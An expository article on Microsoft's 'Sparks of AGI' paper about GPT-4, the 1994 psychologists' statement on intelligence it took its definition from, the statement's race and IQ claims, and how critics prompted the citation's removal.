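# Microsoft's "Sparks of AGI" paper and its psychologists' definition of intelligence

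## The 1994 statement and its definition of intelligence

In March 2023, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck argued in the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" that an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 showed the first signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks. The team took its definition of intelligence from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and 52 researchers signed. The Wall Street Journal printed it on 13 December 1994. The statement also contained claims about race and IQ, and the team removed the citation after critics pointed them out.

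### IQ, psychometrics and the general factor

Psychometrics is the measurement of mental abilities and traits by standardised tests. The best known of these is the intelligence test, which Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues explain in *Intelligence*, the 1996 report of a task force that the American Psychological Association (APA) set up during the same dispute. A full test mixes many kinds of question, such as giving the meanings of words, completing a series of pictures, or picking out the word that does not belong with the others. Psychologists convert the overall result to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15 points, so that about 95% of people score between 70 and 130. The converted score is the IQ, or "intelligence quotient", a name left over from when testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age. Today an IQ gives a person's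 standing among people of the same age.

People who do well on one kind of question tend to be above average on the others too. Psychologists summarise this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying variables that could reproduce the correlations between all the subtests. Charles Spearman, an early British psychologist, emphasised a single variable common to all the tests and called it g, the general factor. Others preferred several separate factors, such as memory and verbal comprehension, and a common compromise is a hierarchy with g at the top. Psychologists still disagree about what g is, and Neisser and colleagues list proposals that include a mere statistical regularity, a kind of mental energy and an index of how fast the nervous system works.

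IQ scores correlate at about 0.50 with school grades and 0.55 with years of education completed. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so IQ accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in grades, which is a lot for a single test.

### The Bell Curve

In autumn 1994 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray published The Bell Curve, a book about intelligence and class in American life. *Race, Genes and I.Q* (1994) set out their case on race in The New Republic. Many of the magazine's staff had objected to publishing it, so the magazine ran it alongside articles condemning it. Herrnstein and Murray argued that a general factor of ability exists, that IQ tests measure it reasonably well, and that a child's score predicts dropping out of high school better than the parents' income or education does. They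 reported that Black Americans scored on average about one standard deviation below white Americans, and they held that neither biased tests nor poverty could fully explain the gap. They thought genes probably played some part, but called themselves "resolutely agnostic" about how large it was.

Part of Herrnstein and Murray's argument rested on arithmetic. If genes account for 60% of the variation in IQ, environment accounts for the other 40%, and a difference of one standard deviation in environment shifts IQ by the square root of 0.4, or about 0.63 standard deviations. For environment alone to produce a gap of one standard deviation in IQ, the average environments of the two groups would have to lie 1.58 standard deviations apart (1 divided by 0.63). That would put the average Black environment at the sixth percentile of white environments, which Herrnstein and Murray considered far from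 what any objective measure showed.

Their own article contains evidence against this reasoning. Average scores have risen in many countries since the tests began, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, and over two generations the rise has been about as large as the gap in question. Herrnstein and Murray accepted that genes could not have changed fast enough to be the main cause. But the same calculation, applied to grandparents and grandchildren, would also require their environments to be implausibly different. Something in the environment evidently changes scores a great deal without showing up in the usual measures of income and schooling.

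Critics attacked the book fiercely, many by dismissing intelligence research as a whole. Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, believed they were misinforming the public and offered The Wall Street Journal an essay. She recalled in 1997, when the journal *Intelligence* reprinted the statement, that the newspaper's features editor, David Brooks, did not want an essay but would consider a short statement of what experts regarded as mainstream, if it had 10 to 15 signatures and reached the paper within two weeks.

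### The definition and the points that followed it

The first of the statement's 25 numbered points is the definition that "Sparks of AGI" later used. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" and names seven abilities that belong to it: reasoning, planning, problem-solving, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, quick learning and learning from experience. Gottfredson added that it is a broader capacity for making sense of one's surroundings and figuring out what to do, not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill or "test-taking smarts".

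This definition is loose. The phrase "among other things" leaves the list open, and the definition doesn't specify how much of each ability is enough or whether a being with five of the seven would count as intelligent. This mattered little in a newspaper primer about humans, who generally have all seven abilities to differing degrees.

In the next point, the signatories declared that intelligence, so defined, can be measured and that "intelligence tests measure it well". This is compatible with their definition, since a test can be a good indicator of an ability without being the ability itself. But it takes evidence to show that a test has construct validity, the psychologists' term for the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures in the population that takes it. The signatories' evidence was mostly about prediction. They held that IQ is strongly related to success in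 education and military training, moderately to social competence and only modestly to law-abidingness, and that a high IQ is a greater advantage in more complex jobs. They also conceded that the tests do not measure creativity, character or personality, and were never meant to.

Psychologists only partly agreed on this definition. The APA task force opened its report with a similar list, which included understanding complex ideas, learning from experience and reasoning, but it also noted that two dozen prominent theorists, recently asked to define intelligence, had given two dozen somewhat different answers. Robert Sternberg, a member of the task force, had long argued that ordinary tests capture analytic ability and largely miss creative and practical ability. Test problems tend to be clearly stated, with all the necessary information and one right answer, whereas a practical problem has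 to be noticed and formulated first. For example, Brazilian street children who had failed mathematics at school could do the sums that their street trade required. In *The General Intelligence Factor*, Gottfredson (1998) wrote that most experts now used g as their working definition, which is much narrower than the seven abilities in her newspaper statement.

Several of the later points concern heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. The signatories estimated the heritability of IQ at between 0.4 and 0.8. They added that nobody is born with a fixed level of intelligence and that genetic differences can sometimes be remedied, as with poor vision. But they also said that no one yet knew how to raise low IQs permanently.

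The 1994 statement said that intelligence tests are not culturally biased against native-born, English-speaking Americans of any race, because scores predict equally accurately for all of them. The APA task force agreed that the tests did not underpredict Black students' later performance. This is a narrow sense of "bias", because a child's score can accurately predict later grades even if poor schooling lowers both. Donald Campbell, a former APA president, similarly objected that the claim did not allow for unequal educational opportunity.

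The signatories also wrote that members of every racial and ethnic group can be found at every IQ level and that the groups' score distributions overlap considerably. They placed the average at about 100 for white Americans and about 85 for Black Americans, with Hispanic groups in between and Jews and East Asians somewhat above 100. Both admirers and critics of the statement tend to overlook point 22, where the signatories acknowledged that there was "no definitive answer" to why the averages differ and warned that the causes of differences between individuals need not be the causes of differences between groups. Most experts, they wrote, thought environment important, "but that genetics could be involved too".

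### Who signed, and who objected

Gottfredson faxed her draft to half a dozen leading researchers for correction. She then made a list of academics to invite, using the elected fellows of several APA divisions, the editorial board of *Intelligence*, the contents pages of specialist books and journals, and colleagues' suggestions. Invitees could not revise the text, and she did not tell them who else was on the list. The table below shows the outcome as Gottfredson reported it.

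| Response | Number |
|---|---|
| Signed | 52 |
| Declined: the statement did not represent the mainstream | 7 |
| Declined: did not know enough to say | 11 |
| Declined: other reasons | 30 |
| No answer by the deadline | 31 |
| Total invited | 131 |

Besides the 11 who did not know enough, 37 people declined to sign. Eleven of them disputed some of the content, including four who rejected the concept of general intelligence. Another 14 seemed to accept the content but disliked the format or outlet, feared for their funding or position, or did not want to be associated with it. The remaining 12 explained little or nothing. So outright disagreement was uncommon among those who answered. But Gottfredson had built the list partly from the editorial board of an intelligence research journal and had given people only days to reply, so the count is a poor guide to what psychologists in general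 believed.

Campbell, who declined to sign, counted only ten measurement experts among the 52 signatories. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation that monitors extremist groups, repeated the count in its profile *Linda Gottfredson* and pointed to signatories with no evident qualification in the subject, such as the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Campbell's standard was strict, and some of the other signatories were influential psychologists. They included Raymond Cattell and John Carroll, two of the three psychologists behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad and narrow groups. Paul Meehl, who had introduced the idea of construct validity with Lee Cronbach in 1955, also signed, though according to Campbell, Cronbach refused.

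The more damaging finding concerns money. The SPLC reported that at least 20 signatories had received grants from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation that dates from 1937 and whose original charter aimed at the eugenic improvement of people descended mainly from white colonial settlers. Gottfredson was a grantee herself. One signatory was a director of the fund and two more, J. Philippe Rushton and Richard Lynn, later became its presidents. A grant does not make a correlation false, and the points about how tests work can be checked against work that the fund never paid for. It does undercut the claim that the 52 were a neutral cross-section of the field, above all on race. (The SPLC also wrote that 31 invitees "ignored" the letter. Gottfredson's own table lists them as people she had not located before the deadline.)

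Robert Plomin, a behavioural geneticist who signed the statement, was still defending it two decades later. In an October 2015 interview with Jim Al-Khalili on BBC Radio 4's *The Life Scientific*, Plomin regretted signing only because it had distracted from research. Plomin considered the basic facts about heritability sound, but found some of what Herrnstein and Murray had made of them bizarre. Thompson (2015), a psychologist who wrote up the interview sympathetically, noted that Plomin also said of racial differences, "I have ducked them all my life". Plomin's defence therefore covers the heritability of differences between individuals and does not support a genetic explanation of the gaps between groups.

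A thought experiment by the biologist Richard Lewontin shows why those two claims are very different. In it, a farmer sows seed from one genetically varied stock in two fields, one well fertilised and the other starved of nutrients. Differences in height within each field come from the plants' genes, but the difference in average height between the fields comes entirely from the soil. Herrnstein and Murray accepted the principle and used a similar example, with corn in Iowa and the Mojave Desert.

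Neisser and colleagues looked for direct evidence and found little, none of which supported the genetic explanation. Among the children of American soldiers stationed in Germany after the Second World War, those with Black fathers and those with white fathers had the same average score. Studies that used blood groups to estimate the African ancestry of Black Americans found no significant correlation with IQ. The task force concluded that nobody knew what caused the gap, that cultural explanations had little direct support so far, and that the genetic one had even less. It also doubted that the gap was stable. The difference in mathematics scores between Black and white 17-year-olds had shrunk from 1.1 standard deviations in 1978 to 0.65 in 1990, although the signatories of the 1994 statement had seen no persuasive evidence of convergence.

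Gottfredson later wrote that the APA report only reinforced her statement. That is largely right about the measurement of intelligence and individual heritability, but not about race. Three of the task force's eleven members, Thomas Bouchard, John Loehlin and Robert Perloff, had signed the statement in December 1994. Fourteen months later they put their names to a unanimous report that found no empirical support for a genetic interpretation of racial gaps in IQ. Mainstream scientists still accept that genes contribute to differences in IQ between individuals, but they have since come to regard the claim that genes explain the gaps between racial groups as discredited.

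## What the Microsoft paper tested and claimed

### Early access to GPT-4

Fourteen Microsoft researchers wrote "Sparks of AGI". Bubeck, a machine learning theorist and former Princeton professor, was the lead author. His co-authors included the mathematician Ronen Eldan, the computer scientist Ece Kamar and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. They could test GPT-4 months before the public because Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Khaleej Times, and was building GPT-4 into a new version of its search engine, Bing.

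GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that OpenAI trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. Lee and Eldan both doubted that such a program could understand what it wrote. Lee began to change his mind at a demonstration in September 2022, according to This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio programme that interviewed four of the researchers. He had expected GPT-4 to answer a question from a school biology exam, but was surprised when it also correctly explained why the answer was right. A limited number of staff then got access on condition of secrecy, and a small group met every Friday to compare results. Eldan gave up his doubts after long mathematical conversations with the model, when he felt he was "running out of ammo".

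The team published a 155-page preprint, a paper released without a journal's peer review, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. They started from the 1994 definition of intelligence, as Sony Interactive Entertainment's *Can ChatGPT Reason?* explains. They gave GPT-4 new tasks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, and compared its answers with those of earlier models, especially ChatGPT. The team reported that GPT-4 came close to human performance in many fields and often far surpassed the earlier models. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system", as quoted in Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*.

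### Why the team wrote its own questions

Machine learning researchers usually compare systems on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck explained why he distrusted them in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview recorded the month the paper was released. OpenAI had not told even the Microsoft team what text it had used to train GPT-4, so the training text might have included a benchmark's questions and answers. Google had hidden an identifying code in its BIG-bench tests as a safeguard, and GPT-4 could reproduce it. Most benchmarks had also become too easy, and some of the abilities that interested the team involve tasks with no single right answer. GPT-4 might score poorly on a film review benchmark for departing from the human examples, even if its own review was better.

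The researchers invented questions that they thought GPT-4 could not have seen before, and followed up on its answers. They considered this approach closer to traditional psychology than to machine learning. They also used some standard tests. In *Paper Review*, a set of slides from Temple University, Sharick (2023) lists two collections of programming problems among the tests, along with scores of around 80% on multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and above 70% on the Multistate Bar Exam.

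Hands-on probing has its own weaknesses. Researchers who invent a question and judge the answer themselves are likely to pay more attention to striking successes than to dull failures, and a single success doesn't show how often the model would fail. The team conceded in the paper's introduction that its approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because the team had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI adjusted it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

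### The unicorn

One night Bubeck, whose three-year-old daughter loved unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ. TikZ is a language that produces diagrams for scientific documents from typed commands for shapes and positions. The version he was testing handled only text, so it could draw only by writing code. The unicorn was crude but recognisable, with an oval body, four rectangular legs with small squares for hooves, a mane, an oval head and a yellow triangle for a horn.

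Bubeck inferred that GPT-4 had grasped the concept of a unicorn because it had assembled the animal from the right parts. He contrasted GPT-4 with older image-recognition systems, which could correctly label a picture of a cat but then fail after a tiny change to the image. He was also fairly sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online.

Kamar suspected that GPT-4 had memorised existing code for drawing a unicorn. To check, the researchers deleted the code for the horn, turned the drawing to face the other way and asked a new session of GPT-4 to add a horn to the altered code. GPT-4 put the horn on the head.

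That check makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had copied one drawing, but it could still have combined patterns from different sources. Its training text probably included a lot of code for drawing animals and many descriptions of unicorns with a horn on the forehead. A model that had learned from both might place a triangle beside the smaller oval without having anything like a mental picture of the animal. Some people would call that having the concept of a unicorn and others would not. More unusual requests are better evidence because there are fewer patterns to borrow. The team also tried some of these, including one Sharick mentions for a person made out of the letters Y, O and H.

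### The book, the eggs and the nail

The researchers meant the stacking puzzle to require some knowledge of the physical world. They told each model they had a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and asked how to stack them stably. ChatGPT suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat and arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, with the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle cap.

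Bubeck told This American Life that this was "absolutely the right answer" and that the answer was not online. The arrangement spreads the laptop's weight over nine eggs, and nobody had programmed GPT-4 with the shapes or strengths of these objects. Bubeck took the answer as a sign that the model could work out a solution using information it had learned about the objects.

But a new puzzle can have a partly familiar solution, and plenty of ordinary writing recommends putting broad, flat things at the bottom of a pile and small things at the top. The full answer, which Fox Business quotes at length, also contains a mistake. GPT-4 stood the nail on its flat end with the point in the air, then wrote that "its sharp tip will prevent it from rolling or sliding off the bottle". A point that touches nothing can't hold a nail in place, so this only sounds like an explanation of stability. The answer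 was still far better than ChatGPT's, so the example is stronger evidence of progress between the two models than of a sound grasp of physics.

### The definition, part by part

In a talk at MIT in March 2023, Bubeck said that anyone who cares about solving problems, abstract thought, complex ideas and reasoning about new things would "have to call GPT-4 intelligent". His list includes four of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition and omits planning, learning quickly and learning from experience.

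The team tested reasoning mainly through programming and mathematics. In mathematics, GPT-4 was good at choosing how to solve a problem, but it made frequent mistakes in routine calculation and was poor at checking its own steps. When the researchers pointed out errors, it often contradicted itself. The researchers also counted its skill at translating between tones and specialisms as evidence of reasoning, because this required handling complex concepts. Sharick questioned whether that kind of mapping was enough to count as reasoning.

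The evidence for problem-solving was stronger. One question was about a population that changed each year. GPT-4 found an expression for the annual change, turned it into a rule linking each year's figure to the previous one, and solved the two resulting equations. ChatGPT failed at every step in several separate attempts. GPT-4 also passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and it outscored every human user of the website on the Amazon interview.

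The team cited tasks that combined distant subjects as evidence of abstraction and comprehension. GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife supporting an electron's campaign for US president. Lee also gave it a puzzle about what other people believe. John leaves a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark then moves it to a box. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would expect to find the cat in the basket. The puzzle is weaker evidence than the invented tasks because it is a well-known type, and the training text may have contained many versions of it.

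GPT-4 fell short most clearly in planning. Bubeck's team gave it the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, or two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. A person would try out a few changes before answering, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. The team also asked for a poem whose last line was the first line in reverse. A human poet would have chosen the first line with the last one in mind, but GPT-4 began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which left it with the ending "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

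The researchers thought these failures came from the way the model writes. It produces one word at a time, can't go back to change earlier words, and has no separate place to try out an ending. For a sum such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, accuracy rose when they told GPT-4 to write out the intermediate steps, since it could then use its own working. This didn't help with every task. The team distinguished incremental tasks, in which each added sentence brings the solution nearer, from discontinuous ones, which depend on a sudden insight. Bubeck also noticed that once GPT-4 had written down a mistake, it would go on making errors to justify it. The team was more cautious about planning in the paper than he was in interviews, and wrote only that it was "not fully clear how far GPT-4 can go".

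GPT-4 learned quickly within a single conversation. Bubeck could invent a programming interface (a set of commands through which one program uses another), describe it in ordinary English and have GPT-4 solve a problem with it. But he would have to describe it again the next day, because GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions and only retraining could change the model itself. Sony Interactive Entertainment says planning was the only ability on the list that the team found missing, but in a passage Sharick quotes from the paper, the team wrote that GPT-4 was arguably "entirely missing the learning from experience".

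In the team's judgement, GPT-4 therefore had four of the seven abilities, a fifth within limits, and serious gaps in the other two. The 1994 definition sets no minimum, so it doesn't determine whether that is enough to count as intelligence.

### What "sparks" meant

Bubeck and Lee told The New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe GPT-4's behaviour and chose "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imaginations. They did not claim that AGI had arrived. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted the team's explanation that progress towards AGI did not mean that GPT-4 was perfect, came close to doing everything a human can, or had its own motives and goals.

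In the podcast, Bubeck accepted his interviewer's distinction between "lowercase" and capital-letter AGI. He considered GPT-4 generally intelligent in the lowercase sense because it could reason about any topic, use tools and interact with people. He thought it would count as capital-letter AGI if it also had a lasting memory and could learn new concepts. He didn't think it needed a body. He also didn't think a general intelligence must cope with every possible environment or always make the best decision, since humans do neither.

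The paper makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models. The side-by-side comparisons support this well, although The Decoder pointed out that extra training data might explain some of the improvement. The second, that GPT-4 was an early version of AGI, depends on the threshold for AGI, which the team set high. In the version that Sharick reviewed in October 2023, AGI means having broad abilities at or above human level, "including reasoning, planning, and the ability to learn from experience". GPT-4 was weak at planning and kept nothing it learned, so by this standard it lacked two of those three abilities.

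### Bubeck's later defence

Bubeck left Microsoft in October 2024 to work on AGI at OpenAI, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. This definition is a test of what a system can produce, and it includes none of the seven abilities in the 1994 definition.

In March 2025 Bubeck debated the linguist Emily Bender, who had helped coin the term "stochastic parrot" for language models that mimic their training text without understanding it. He still held that benchmarks cannot show understanding and that people have to judge it by probing a system, according to Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). But he had softened his claim since 2023, when he said of the unicorn that GPT-4 "really understood something". He now said that understanding was "in the eye of the beholder" and that language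 models were both parrot and spark. He suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more. That is a reasonable way to judge a tool, but a textbook could also pass this test, so passing it is little evidence that a chatbot understands anything.

Bubeck has been more consistent about mathematics. He and his co-authors wrote that "perhaps the only real test of understanding" was to produce new knowledge, such as new theorems, which language models could not yet do. At OpenAI, he has described mathematics as the key test on the road to AGI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports. He now leads the company's mathematical research, according to Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*.

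Newport argued in 2024 that language models like GPT-4 would never be able to plan, however large they became. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-made solutions to problems across mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discussed one of them, a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which is a basic tool of signal processing. Research of that kind takes far more planning than the one-number puzzle that GPT-4 failed to solve.

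## How the citation was challenged and removed

### Bender follows the footnote

Bubeck announced the paper in March 2023, tweeting that "the sparks of #AGI have been ignited". BigDATAwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023) covered the paper on 30 March, and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments cited it as evidence that AI systems were starting to compete with humans at general tasks.

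Emily Bender, the linguist who later debated Bubeck, looked up the source of the paper's definition of intelligence. Near the end of the paper, she had noticed a remark that the field might need a more robust definition, so she went back to the introduction to find the one it used. The introduction credited that definition to "a group of 52 psychologists" who had signed an editorial in 1994. Bender described her search on 7 April 2023 in *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella*, an episode of the podcast she presents with Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute.

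The editorial opened with a reference to The Bell Curve. Bender hoped at first that the psychologists were objecting to a racist book that misrepresented their field. Then she reached the editorial's points about race, several of which she read aloud on the podcast. She already thought AGI and IQ testing were connected, but she had not expected the connection to be "this overt".

In an undated thread on the forum r/SneerClub, a user called ZenosTortoise pointed out that Bubeck had also quoted the definition about 14 minutes into a recorded talk. On 12 April, the web developer Baldur Bjarnason linked to the SPLC's profile of Gottfredson and identified her as the writer of the definition the Microsoft paper was built on.

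Bender and Hanna write in their 2025 book, The AI Con, that they told Bubeck about the context and contents of the 1994 statement, and that he and his co-authors "quickly scrubbed" both the citation and the definition. The passage appears in an excerpt published by Live Science, *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*. Their account is the only source for this exchange, since neither Bubeck nor Microsoft appears to have commented on it publicly. The change itself is better documented. Bender read the original wording aloud in April, and Sharick quoted different wording in a review dated 4 October 2023. By then the team had written that there was "no generally agreed upon definition of intelligence", although people broadly accepted that it was not limited to one domain or task.

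The new version therefore appeared between 7 April and 4 October, probably early in that period if the team acted as quickly as Bender and Hanna say. Bender and Hanna date the paper to April 2023, a month late, perhaps because they were citing the revised version. Neither they nor Sharick gives the exact date of the revision or mentions any explanation from the team.

### Correcting a preprint

The team had posted its paper on the preprint site arXiv, where authors can replace a paper at any time. Each new version is numbered and becomes the one readers see by default, while the old versions stay available. Authors can add a comment about what they changed, but they don't have to. Journals, by contrast, normally publish a correction notice when authors make a substantial change to an article.

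Many researchers would call this an ordinary correction, since readers found a problem, Bubeck and his coauthors fixed it, and the old text is still available for comparison. Even Bender and Hanna wrote that the quick response was "to Bubeck's credit". Werdmuller (2023) was more suspicious. In *AGI Researchers Stop Quoting White Supremacists Challenge (Impossible)*, he recommended an essay of the same name and singled out its point that preprint sites let companies "whitewash embarrassing mistakes".

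"Whitewash" is too strong a word, because the old versions are still available. But few people read superseded versions, and the press had already covered this paper and the pause letter had cited it. Sharick complained in October that the authors "don't really define" intelligence, and showed no sign of knowing that an earlier version had defined it. A short note in the text explaining what had changed and why would help readers who don't know about the earlier version.

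### A careless citation

Bender and Hanna were right that the Microsoft team cited the 1994 statement without paying attention to what it said about race. The statement's first sentence mentions The Bell Curve, so even a quick look would have revealed the context. The passage that Bender read out presented the definition as psychologists' attempt to capture the essence of intelligence, and didn't mention the dispute. It was also wrong to describe all the signatories as psychologists, since they included an ecologist.

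It is much less clear that the team sympathised with those claims. One forum commenter wondered whether Bubeck had chosen the definition deliberately, and Bender said on the podcast that "if you scratch an AI practitioner, you find a racist". Neither offered any evidence about the Microsoft researchers beyond the citation, and its quick removal suggests they did not mean to endorse the rest of the statement. Hanna more plausibly suggested that computer scientists borrow from neighbouring fields for convenience, and that intelligence appeals to them because it looks measurable and already has a body of research.

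Bubeck's team could have found the 1994 definition without its context. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 70-odd definitions for AI researchers, including this one. The entry credits it to a "common statement with 52 expert signatories" and doesn't mention race or *The Bell Curve*. The collection came out 16 years before Bubeck's team used the definition, but it is not known whether they found it there.

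The critics also made mistakes. In the book excerpt, Bender and Hanna quote Gottfredson's claim that genes matter more than environment "in creating IQ differences among individuals", then refer to "these claims about the inherent hierarchies of racial intelligence". But the quotation is about individuals, and the signatories said there was no definitive answer about differences between groups. Bender and Hanna also write that The Bell Curve attributed racial differences mostly to genes, whereas Herrnstein and Murray claimed to be agnostic about how much genes contributed. The critics didn't need to overstate the case, because the statement did rank racial groups by average IQ and suggest that genes might be involved, which was reason enough not to cite it without comment.

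### What the paper lost

Bender and Hanna also object that the revised paper has no well-sourced definition of intelligence, and Sharick independently reached much the same view. The loss matters because the 1994 definition gave readers seven abilities to check GPT-4 against, including planning and learning from experience, where it did badly. The replacement mainly requires a broad range of abilities, which was GPT-4's greatest strength.

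The team removed the citation to the 1994 source but kept three abilities from its list in the definition of AGI: reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

Bender and Hanna write that the Microsoft team "had no other source to cite for a definition of intelligence", but Legg and Hutter list 18 definitions from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. One of these is the APA task force's similar list of abilities, which would have served the team almost as well and came from a report that found no support for a genetic explanation of racial gaps in IQ.

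The team apparently also knew of other definitions. Sharick's slides include Legg and Hutter's own, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and one from the AI researcher François Chollet, who emphasises how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Sharick then adds a definition by Pei Wang with the comment that it "was not in the paper", which implies that the others were.

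Bender and Hanna may have meant that every possible source would have had the same problem, since they go on to say that discussions of intelligence are "race science all the way down". Some entries in the collection fit that description, such as those from Herrnstein and Murray and from Arthur Jensen, the psychologist best known for arguing that genes help explain racial gaps in IQ. But the psychologist Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as a combination of abilities needed to survive and advance "within a particular culture", which is hard to use to rank races. Most of the AI researchers wrote about how well a system achieves its goals and did not compare groups of people.

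### The argument from eugenics

Bender and Hanna's broadest claim is that the project of identifying general intelligence is "inherently racist and ableist to its core". They argue that people have used IQ tests and the idea of general intelligence to justify racial, gender and class inequality for more than a century. In the October 2023 podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Hanna traced the idea to Spearman's g and how it was used to present differences between people as ingrained. Bender had argued in April that the test situation itself favours children who are used to the way white middle-class families talk, whatever the questions. They conclude that general intelligence cannot be measured, and that AGI researchers make the same mistake when they treat it as a quantity for ranking people and machines.

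This history is a good reason to examine claims about IQ carefully, but an idea's origin does not make it false. Statistics has a similar past. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, were committed eugenicists. DAIR's resource page on AGI and eugenics, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. The APA task force nevertheless used correlations as evidence against the genetic explanation of racial gaps.

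Bender's point about the test situation challenges IQ tests more directly. The tests predict grades accurately, but that does not fully answer her point, because schools may reward the same familiarity with middle-class conversation. Even if she is right, that doesn't show that a machine cannot be generally intelligent, because "general" means something different in AI.

In psychometrics, the general factor, or g, describes a pattern in how people's test scores differ. In AI, a general system is the opposite of a narrow one, such as a program that can only play chess. The AI researcher Peter Voss, whose definition Legg and Hutter include, describes AGI in terms of "the ability to learn anything". A machine could have that ability even if g were a statistical illusion and every IQ test were worthless. The Microsoft team made the two meanings of "general" easier to confuse by taking its definition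 from a statement defending IQ testing.

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a related argument about why people want to build AGI. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Gebru said in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that she was mainly interested in how eugenic thought had influenced both the wish to build AGI and people's expectations of what it would do.

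Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because engineers test a system against a specific use and AGI has no defined use. Jaiswal (2025), a human rights consultant who summarised the paper, adds that hunger, war and climate change do not persist simply because the world lacks intelligence. Neither point depends on any claim about eugenics.

The historical argument is harder to apply to "Sparks of AGI". The argument may help explain why some wealthy people fund AGI, and Bender and Hanna give Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen as examples, who have both urged people in rich societies to have more children. But Bubeck's team was testing GPT-4 while integrating it with a search engine, as BigDATAwire reported. The motives of AGI's funders are not evidence about whether the team judged GPT-4 correctly.

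Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist* responds to the eugenics argument by describing Gebru as part of a "cottage industry of anti-AI zealotry" and saying she believes that AGI is "a white supremacist fantasy". That caricatures a paper that also makes an engineering argument about testing. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) offer a more useful alternative in *Unsocial Intelligence*, although they were not writing a rebuttal. They agree that anyone who defines AGI makes social and political choices, often while presenting them as technical. But they don't regard such choices as misguided in themselves, and they want more people to help make them.

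### Ranking minds on one scale

Bender and Hanna's objection to ranking minds does not depend on who wrote the definition. A philosophy paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, describes the same assumption, that minds can be ranked on a single scale, without relying on the history of race. People commonly place narrow AI below humans, AGI at about the human level and superintelligence above it. Predictions of exponential growth in intelligence also require intelligence to be a single quantity.

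Systems with different strengths are hard to rank. If one is better at mathematics and another is better at planning, neither ranks higher overall until someone decides how much each ability counts. GPT-4 was an extreme case of uneven ability. Bubeck told Microsoft Research that it could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems and still make "elementary school mistakes when adding two numbers". He called it a different type of intelligence from that of humans, and he and his co-authors wrote that its patterns of intelligence were "decidedly not human-like". They had therefore already accepted part of the critics' point, even though they used human-level ability as the threshold for AGI.

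Some AI research also measures intelligence on a single scale without using IQ. Legg and Hutter turned their definition into a formula that gives each agent one score, based on how well it would do across every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. The formula does not draw on racial comparisons, but anyone who rejects ranking minds on a single scale would have to reject it too.

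One can also believe in AGI without a single scale. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in October 2023 that AGI had already arrived, and linked to the Microsoft paper in their first sentence. They wanted to judge general intelligence by "a multi-dimensional scorecard, not a single yes-no proposition". When Bender and Hanna discussed the article on their podcast, Bender asked how Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would define what was on the scorecard, and Hanna complained that they had sidestepped the history of IQ. A scorecard avoids the need to add everything up, but Bender's question still needs an answer, because someone has to choose the abilities to include and show that the tests measure them in a machine.

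## Whether tests made for people can show general intelligence in a machine

### The objections of 2023

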